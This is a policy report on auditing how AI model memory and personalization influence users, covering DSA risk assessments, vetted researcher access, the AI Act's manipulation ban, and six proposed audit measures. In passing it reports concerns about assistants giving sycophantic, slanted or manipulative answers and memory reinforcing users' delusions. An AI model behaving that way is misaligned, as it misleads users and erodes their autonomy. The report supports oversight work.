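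Article 35 gives a company a better reason to measure influence. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), mitigation measures must be effective and tailored to the specific risks, and companies must consider how those measures affect rights such as freedom of expression. A company would struggle to show that a change made answers less slanted without measuring the slant before and after.

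The annual audit checks whether the company has met its duties, so an auditor might approve a careful assessment that contains no estimate of influence. OpenAI will also choose its own auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

The public will have to wait for OpenAI's risk assessments and audits. The first services to be designated, in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024, 19 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear in about March 2028. Penalties are slow too. In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping site Temu, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

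### An answer without profiling

Article 38 could guarantee auditors a baseline to compare personalized answers with, if it required ChatGPT to let users either turn memory off or open a temporary chat. ChatGPT already offers both options, but OpenAI could withdraw or change them.

It is unclear how Article 38 applies to chatbots. It covers recommender systems, which suggest or rank information, but ChatGPT usually writes a single answer. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that an algorithm still selects the sources behind that answer, and that using memory across sessions should count as profiling under EU data protection law. On this view, letting users turn memory off and use a temporary chat could satisfy the article.

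Olaizola Rosenblat doubts that the idea of a non-profiling option fits a conversation at all. Someone can reveal their job, health and politics within one conversation, and the model will use all of it. Banning the use of earlier messages in the same conversation would make the assistant nearly useless, since it couldn't answer a follow-up question. For an audit of memory, a rule that excluded only information from outside the current conversation would be enough, provided it also covered custom instructions and linked apps, which can stay active when memory is off.

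### Whether the duties cover memory

The biggest open question is how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", but nobody has yet settled whether ordinary chat and memory count as related systems.

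On the narrow reading, the duties apply only to search and whatever directly supports it. The user figure that triggered the designation counts only search users, and the Commission has designated parts of other services before. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, and that WhatsApp's designation rests on how many people use its public Channels feature. A private conversation with ChatGPT about a marriage looks more like messaging than like a web search.

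On the broad reading, chat and memory are covered because users can't separate them from search. ChatGPT decides when to search and may use remembered details to write the query. The same model combines the search results and the user's notes in one answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, and note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that ChatGPT does a search engine's job even without web access, because it answers open-ended questions from what it learned in training.

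The broad reading seems stronger for memory than for chat in general. Memory that changes a search query or how its results are used is clearly part of how the search service works. Relationship advice that ChatGPT gives without searching is harder to include, although Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potentially disempowering conversations on Claude in that kind of topic. As of February 2026, no court had ruled on how the DSA's definition of a search engine applies to generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

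The narrow reading would also distort an audit. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If memory affects when ChatGPT searches, the answers that used a search will come from different questions with memory on than with memory off. A difference in slant could then come from the questions rather than from how ChatGPT answered them. An auditor needs all the answers to a fixed set of questions, including answers written without a search.

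### What vetted researchers can request

Article 40(4) is the most promising route for outsiders. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to request the data from the company on their behalf. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The project must also concern risks in the EU, so a study like Princeton's audit of the US midterms wouldn't qualify, though a similar study of a European election could.

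The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 1.7.2025* (2025). Its examples of data that researchers can request include:

- the content that individual users saw and how they responded to it
- the data used to personalize recommendations
- the results of A/B tests and other tests of new features
- records of changes to content moderation systems

For ChatGPT, this data could include the notes the assistant read before answering, which outsiders can't reliably reconstruct. It could also include the results of any experiment in which OpenAI withheld memory from some users. The regulator can require researchers to analyze sensitive data in a secure environment, without taking a copy. A company can't refuse access simply because the data is commercially valuable, though it can ask for stricter conditions.

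But researchers can request only data that exists. If OpenAI has never surveyed users with and without the memory feature, Article 40(4) doesn't require it to start. Researchers can't measure memory's effect on users from conversation logs alone unless OpenAI assigned the feature at random.

Timing could also be a problem. The regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application and can extend the deadline. A team that applied in early January 2027 might not get an answer until late April, after the first round of the French presidential election. Lorente and Gardhouse report that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, so many of the unpersonalized conversations from January would be gone by then.

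### Why public data helps so little

Article 40(12) has looser conditions. Researchers don't need to belong to a research organization, and they apply directly to the company. The right covers data publicly accessible on the service's interface, such as posts and comments on a social network.

ChatGPT has very little public content for researchers to study. Paying users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT for others to use, and researchers could study those. Users can also share a conversation by link, but Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations. These conversations are also a poor sample, because users choose which ones to share.

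Public data also can't show personalization, because the tailored answers are in private accounts. Conversations donated by volunteers are more useful to outsiders, who can collect them without a regulator's approval.

### How vetted access has worked so far

Vetted access is new and has started slowly. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 data requests that researchers made across all EU member states in 2024, before the detailed rules existed. None produced meaningful data, and one authority rejected requests because they weren't in its national language.

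The full procedure has been available since October 29, 2025. Much of the work falls to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their European base there, as does OpenAI. Before the launch, the regulator surveyed researchers who might apply. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next* reports that 103 of the 116 respondents planned to apply within a year, making 602 requests in total.

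Early results fell far short of that. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications, and researchers had withdrawn six of them. The Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026. Later that year, Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* reported that the regulator had not yet requested any data from a company. One team described its rejection in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). In May 2026, the Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests.

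In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. This study is close to an audit of an assistant because it examines how AI answers change what people read. But a study of clicks across a whole service needs much less private data than a study of what ChatGPT remembers about its users.

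Even the simpler right to public data has needed enforcement. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that all involved suspected failures to provide it. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken this rule. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. OpenAI may comply better, but researchers planning a study for 2027 should have another source of data ready.

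### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended these effects. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

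The ban therefore depends on what people would have done otherwise. A randomized trial could estimate this for a group, and the article refers to groups as well as individuals, but it doesn't require companies to run such a trial.

The ban would probably not cover the small shifts found in the Princeton audit. Putting more emphasis on one party's arguments isn't necessarily a manipulative technique, and a slightly slanted answer rarely causes significant harm to the reader. The concern about memory is that small effects could add up across a population, but the ban is better suited to cases where an assistant knowingly exploits someone's fears to sell them something.

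The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring measurement. It is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to always assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk includes personalized targeting and influence during long conversations. Signatories must evaluate their models and report to the EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

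These evaluations could still miss a product's influence on its users. The code mainly covers what a model could do to large populations or important decision-makers, whereas an audit of memory examines how an assistant affects its users in ordinary use. A company might test the model without any stored notes, or count manipulative tactics, even though that count did not reliably predict changes in belief in the experiment by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues. The DSA and the AI Act also overlap, but their duties "do not map neatly" onto each other, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, so a company may need separate assessments of the same feature.

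### Reporting rules in California and China

Few rules outside the EU require companies to measure or report effects on users. One exception is California's SB 243, signed in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 2027, their operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

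The number of referrals is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a company's software catches 50% of conversations that call for a referral, and an update raises this to 80%. Referrals would then rise by 60% with no change in users' distress. Regulators also can't tell from the number whether the chatbot caused anyone's distress. The number would be more informative alongside the number of users and the software's error rates.

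China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to carry out a safety assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The safety assessment would cover matters such as how long people used the service and how the provider handled high-risk users. These requirements come closer to measuring influence than a count of referrals does. But providers would report to the government, not to independent researchers, and tracking every user's emotions creates privacy risks.

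### The risk of auditing without permission

Researchers can audit an assistant from outside without waiting for a regulator, but they may break its terms of use. Audits that use browser extensions rely on automated extraction of the assistant's output, which OpenAI's terms have prohibited for ChatGPT. Audits with simulated users may also involve false names or birth dates.

In the United States, researchers' main fear used to be prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, but that risk has fallen. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fake profiles, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms was not by itself a crime under the Act. A year later, the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*.

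Civil lawsuits are still possible. In 2022, a federal court found that the data company hiQ Labs had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts. hiQ was a business, and a court might be more sympathetic to academics. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had studied hate speech on the platform, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024. But a small research group may not be able to afford to defend itself, even if it would win.

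A company can also respond to an audit by closing accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw. In an audit of an assistant, volunteers could lose their own accounts, along with years of conversations and saved notes. Researchers should warn them about this and help them download their data first.

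The DSA gives European researchers only partial protection. In its case against X, the Commission objected to terms that barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. That objection doesn't extend to private conversations, even when users have agreed to share them. Vetted access avoids the problem because the law requires the company to provide the data, but researchers then depend on the company's records of what its assistant told people.

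## What a regulator could reasonably require

Even the EU's right of access covers only data that a company already holds. A regulator who wants to know how an assistant influences a population has to ask for more, and a demand is reasonable if it passes four tests:

- It answers a question that outsiders can't answer by themselves.
- Its cost fits the size of the service.
- It exposes no user who hasn't agreed to take part.
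- Someone other than the company can check the result.

The six requirements below can pass all four tests, though two need a pilot. Publishing everyone's conversations would fail the third test, and a signed statement that memory doesn't slant answers would fail the fourth.

### Test accounts with a loadable memory

The company would give auditors accounts on its ordinary consumer product, with a tool for inserting notes about an invented user and resetting the account afterwards. Auditors could then compare accounts that differ in a single belief, such as whether the user trusts vaccines, which they couldn't do with volunteers' accounts.

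Auditors currently have to get an assistant to store each fact through conversation. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in *FORGETMENOT*, and collecting the data took about 400 hours over two months. Resetting an account is also unreliable. After the researchers deleted everything, ChatGPT still revealed 17.8% of the personal details they asked about, averaged over their tests, and Claude revealed 2.1%. Delay could explain some of this, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to work through its systems.

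Wang and colleagues, who ran the 800-user study, asked companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic profiles that resemble those of real users as a group. Auditors could load these into test accounts instead of guessing what a typical user's notes contain. They should also be able to load an invented chat history, because inserting finished notes skips the step where the product decides what to store.

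Running the tests would cost little. An audit with 50 profiles, 100 questions, memory on and off, and ten answers per combination needs 100,000 answers. A service with 100 million conversations a day produces that many in under a minute and a half. Building the loading tool would cost more, though a company that tests its own memory system presumably has something similar.

The obvious way for a company to cheat is to recognize the test accounts and give them blander answers. To catch this, auditors could copy the assistant's notes about consenting volunteers into test accounts, along with details such as location, and ask the same questions from both sets of accounts. If the volunteers' own accounts get clearly more slanted answers, the regulator could require the company to explain the difference.

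### A full export and protection for audits by consent

ChatGPT users can already download part of the data OpenAI holds about them. According to the company's page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file contains their chat history and "other relevant account data", but the page doesn't mention memory. The files that Dash and colleagues studied contained notes from the older memory system, but the newer running summary may not be included in the download.

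A full export would include everything about the user that can affect an answer. Sampson and Bogen (2025) list the possible sources in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. These include earlier messages, stored memories, account settings and a model retrained on one person's data. The brief doesn't propose an audit regime, but its list is a good checklist for an export. Some systems compress a user's behaviour into a profile made up of a long string of numbers. Users would learn nothing from reading the numbers, so the company should also let them see an answer with that profile switched off.

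Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies disclose all user information that can influence an assistant's later behaviour. In their study, they gave fictional users unusual details that an assistant could learn only from the conversations, then compared what it revealed when questioned with the memory it showed users. On average, the visible memory contained about 20% less. An auditor can test a company's export of user information in the same way. If the assistant uses a planted detail that the export omits, the export is incomplete.

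Data exports cost companies little, and they let volunteers share records of real, long-term use. The donated ChatGPT histories described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. A company could still frustrate researchers with delays and awkward formats. OpenAI's exports can take a week to arrive, and the download link for those requested in ChatGPT's settings expires after 24 hours, which makes it harder to collect data from a thousand volunteers. A standard format would help. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a memory that users control and can move between tools. If that existed, auditors could load one volunteer's memory into several assistants and compare the answers.

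Volunteers and researchers also need legal protection. Facebook shut out researchers in 2021, saying their work violated users' privacy. The researchers, hundreds of their peers, and regulators disputed that claim, according to Bogen. A law could settle such disputes in advance by barring companies from suing or closing accounts over an audit if participants gave informed consent and the researchers keep the data secure.

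The law should also give people time to withdraw data they have donated. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned participants that the researchers could not delete a donated history later, because they kept no link between the person and the data. If researchers kept the link for two weeks and then destroyed it, people could withdraw during that time and their data would be anonymous afterward.

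### A dated log of changes

Each log entry would state what changed in the memory system, on which day, in which countries, on which plans and for what share of accounts. During the 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* could give free and international users no date more exact than "over the coming weeks". An auditor who finds that an account's answers changed that summer can't tell whether the account had the new system by then.

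The log should also record when stored notes begin to affect advertising. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before its designation under the DSA.

For major launches, a regulator could require companies to give confidential notice several weeks ahead, and could pass that notice to an independent survey team. The team could then survey people in the countries due to get the launch early and those due to get it late, before it began anywhere. This would turn an ordinary staged launch into a usable experiment at almost no cost to the company.

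The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) is a partial precedent. It requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and publish the results for every version tested. But those results cover what people view and engage with, not what they believe, and a company could avoid the rule by testing on fewer than 1,000 users at a time.

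A log of changes to the assistant reveals nothing about individual users and costs little, because engineers need these records anyway. The main risk is vague entries such as "improved memory". Auditors can look for omissions by asking the assistant the same questions from test accounts every week and checking for sudden shifts in its answers that match no entry. They would need a strict threshold for significance, because tracking 20 measures a week means 1,040 comparisons a year. About 52 of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, but only about one would at the 0.1% level.

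### Statistics on groups and on the spread

A company, unlike any outsider, can choose 10,000 of its users at random, ask its assistant the same questions with and without each user's notes in the background, and keep only the scores. Nobody would read the notes, and the users would never see the answers. This test resembles the Princeton election audit but uses a random sample instead of volunteers. Asking twenty questions twice in each setting for every user would produce 800,000 answers, or about 12 minutes of traffic for a service with 100 million conversations a day.

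The company would publish the average shift, the shift for each group chosen beforehand, and the spread across users. Minnesota's statute requires social media platforms to publish usage figures for account holders from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th. The extremes matter for assistants too. If memory moves answers by 2 points for one user in 100 and has no effect on anyone else, the average shift is only 0.02 points and the median is zero.

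Only ten people in a sample of 10,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile, so it is safer to publish how many users' answers moved by more than a fixed amount, such as 1 point, because differential privacy adds very little noise to a single count. The report should state the total ε per user per year. It should also give the AI judge's error rates separately for answers with and without memory.

Users can be grouped by characteristics such as language, age band, length of use and the amount of stored information. They should not be grouped by political party, because the company would have to label their politics. Comparisons between parties should rely on people who have told researchers their views.

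Georgetown Law (2025) recommends that companies publish controlled experiments comparing short and long memory, to measure the increase in sycophancy caused by memory. The background test could make this comparison by giving the assistant no notes, then a month of notes, then all of them.

A company could cheat by training its assistant on the questions or by picking a lenient judge. The regulator should therefore draw the questions from an unpublished pool and replace them after each round. Checking the judge is harder because human scorers would have to read answers that may contain private details. They could instead score answers from test accounts and consenting volunteers, although the judge's error rates might differ for other users.

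### A holdout group for major memory launches

Meeting these demands does not show whether anyone's beliefs changed. Finding out requires withholding the new memory feature from a group of new accounts and having an independent body survey people with and without it.

For social media, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a report by researchers and technologists, already calls for continuous holdout experiments of 12 months or more, with public results and independent audits. The institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) puts the proposal into legal text. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) contain nearly the same definitions. The Minnesota bill would require companies to compare the holdout group with all other users every year and pay for an annual audit.

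These bills would need changes to work for assistants. They cover systems that select or rank items such as posts, a definition that fits chatbots poorly because they write their own answers. Minnesota's bill would also exempt the holdout group from every design change, so nobody could tell which change had caused a difference between the groups. A group held out from an assistant's memory feature should receive all other updates.

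The audit would also have to measure different outcomes. Under the Minnesota bill, the outcome is "long-term user value", meaning how well the results match users' expressed preferences, and the company chooses the metrics. Users can be satisfied with an assistant that has misled them, so the independent body should choose the outcomes and include beliefs about specific issues, wellbeing, and habits such as reading the news.

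Minnesota's exemption for urgent fixes is worth keeping as it is. Officials could exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm, provided the changes didn't increase engagement or revenue. A company that finds its assistant's memory is reinforcing users' delusions should be able to fix the problem for everyone at once.

This is the most burdensome demand. Some users would go without a useful feature for a year, and detecting small effects would take tens of thousands of survey responses. A company could also make the version without memory so clumsy that people abandoned it, or split a launch into pieces that each seem minor.

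Some kinds of tampering are easy to detect. If the company randomly assigns 1% of 10 million new accounts to the holdout, the holdout should contain about 100,000 accounts, with a standard deviation of about 315. A holdout of 97,000 would be more than nine standard deviations too small, so either the assignment wasn't random or someone removed accounts. An auditor should also compare the share of people who leave each group.

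### Secure access for vetted researchers

Fixed reports cover only the questions someone thought to include. Vetted researchers in the EU will be able to request some of OpenAI's internal data, but other countries would have to create such a right. They could also improve on the EU's version by letting researchers run new analyses on the company's systems. The researchers would submit code and receive only totals with noise added, so they would never hold anyone's conversations.

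Each study would take staff time on both sides, so this demand suits only the largest services. Progress may also be slow. Bogen writes that earlier programmes for sharing platform data ran into mistakes, delays and legal complexity. Deadlines backed by fines would prevent some of the delay. To check for missing data, researchers could compare volunteers' exports with the company's records for the same accounts.

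Researchers must also be free to publish. On December 9, 2025, dozens of US attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Replika and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. They asked for audits by outsiders such as academics, who could publish without the company's approval, Storyboard18 reported. A fair compromise would give the company 30 days to point out privacy leaks, but no power to block publication.

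### The case against mandatory audits

The best argument against requiring any of this is that the measured effects are small and regulators have better-documented harms to deal with. Tailoring political arguments added less than half a point out of 100 to their persuasive effect, and giving a chatbot memory for four weeks had no detectable effect on users' wellbeing.

But those trials lasted weeks, whereas OpenAI describes a memory system for hundreds of millions of people over several years. Small effects can also matter. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, on the six-month feed experiment, calls a change of 0.03 standard deviations small but important, partly because it compares well with the most similar earlier experiments. The objection still justifies a time limit on the requirement. If two large holdouts rule out any effect as large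 as a threshold set in advance, the regulator should drop the requirement.

Companies will also say that audits expose trade secrets. How an assistant decides what to remember is a competitive advantage, and a detailed log would show rivals what works. It could also help people who want to plant false memories in someone's account. However, none of the six demands requires a company to publish its code or model, and a user's own notes are hardly a trade secret. The regulator could receive the full log immediately and publish a shorter version six months later. Minnesota's bill has a similar compromise for feeds. Companies would sort their ranking factors into four groups by importance instead of publishing the exact weights.

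The privacy objection is harder to answer, because chats mention many people who never agreed to share their information. A model judged that 3.6% of the donated conversations Zaman and Hoque studied posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for instance because they linked a stigmatized illness to a name or an exact location. Their precautions are a sensible minimum. Software removed names and other identifiers as soon as the files arrived, and the researchers analyzed the text with a model on their own computers instead of sending it to a company.

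Removing names from donated chats doesn't protect a friend whose story is recognizable, so researchers should not publish the chats or pass them to a government. Test accounts avoid this problem because they involve no real people. The background test uses real notes, so users should be able to opt out, and the company should report how many do.

Compliance has fixed costs that a company with a thousand employees can absorb but a start-up with ten may not survive, so rules meant to restrain the largest assistants could protect them from competition. Small services should therefore be exempt from the expensive requirements, since regulators would learn little from imposing them on such services. If an app with 100,000 users held out 1% of them and got survey answers from a fifth of that group, it would have 200 responses. It could then reliably detect only an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations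 or more, even if it surveyed everyone else.

The most serious danger is that a government could collect data on its citizens' political beliefs. A file linking people's opinions to their private conversations would help anyone who wanted to find dissenters. A government could also use a published measure of slant to push companies toward answers it likes, while calling those answers neutral.

American courts may object as well. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Social Media Algorithms (H 7954)* (2026) opposed a bill regulating how platforms use algorithms, warning that it could violate the First Amendment. South Carolina lawmakers tried to reduce the legal risk by requiring reports from outside auditors instead of companies' own risk assessments. The Algorithmic Update's *February 2026* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, considered the audit requirement unconstitutional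 too.

A university or another independent body should run any surveys of people's beliefs, keep the answers separate from names, and give the regulator only averages, so that the state doesn't hold individual answers. The law should require companies to measure their assistants' slant but forbid the regulator to set a target for it. Publishing the figures would still put some pressure on companies, which no rule can remove. Where courts and universities aren't independent, a regulator shouldn't survey beliefs at all, but audits with invented users would still be possible because they collect no data about citizens.

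### A package for services of different sizes

| Monthly users | Ready now | After a successful pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | Full export; protection for audits by consent | Nothing |
| 1 million to 45 million | The same, plus a dated log and test accounts | Statistics on groups and spread, once a year |
| Over 45 million | The same, plus access for vetted researchers | Statistics twice a year; a holdout group for major memory launches |

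The upper threshold is the DSA's, which equals about a tenth of the EU's population, and a smaller country could use a tenth of its own. The lower one is a judgment about when a company can afford to maintain a testing tool. The Minnesota Legislature's *Scope; Exclusions* sets a much lower threshold for the state's social media transparency rules, at 10,000 monthly account holders in the state. That threshold would be reasonable for an export but far too low for a holdout.

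Size is an imperfect guide to risk, since a small companion app can strongly influence lonely users. A regulator could apply the next tier's requirements to such apps, except for the holdout, which would still be too small to be useful. California legislators have considered treating companion chatbots separately. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two bills that would require yearly assessments of risks to children and independent audits reported to the state's attorney general. By August 2026, each had passed the chamber where it began.

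Companies could start the log immediately and extend their existing exports within months. Protecting audits by consent requires only a change in the law. Test accounts depend on the loading tool, but auditors could begin with Claude because users can already edit its notes by hand. The EU has a legal framework for vetted access that other countries can copy.

The statistics need a pilot because nobody knows whether AI judges can score slant consistently enough for an official figure. One company could run the background test in one country, with two independent teams each choosing its own AI judges. The method would be ready if both teams found shifts in the same direction and of similar size.

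A holdout pilot could cover one launch and last six months, after which everyone would get the feature. It should test whether people with and without memory answer the survey at similar rates, whether the independent body can match enough answers to accounts, and whether privacy specialists can identify anyone from the results.
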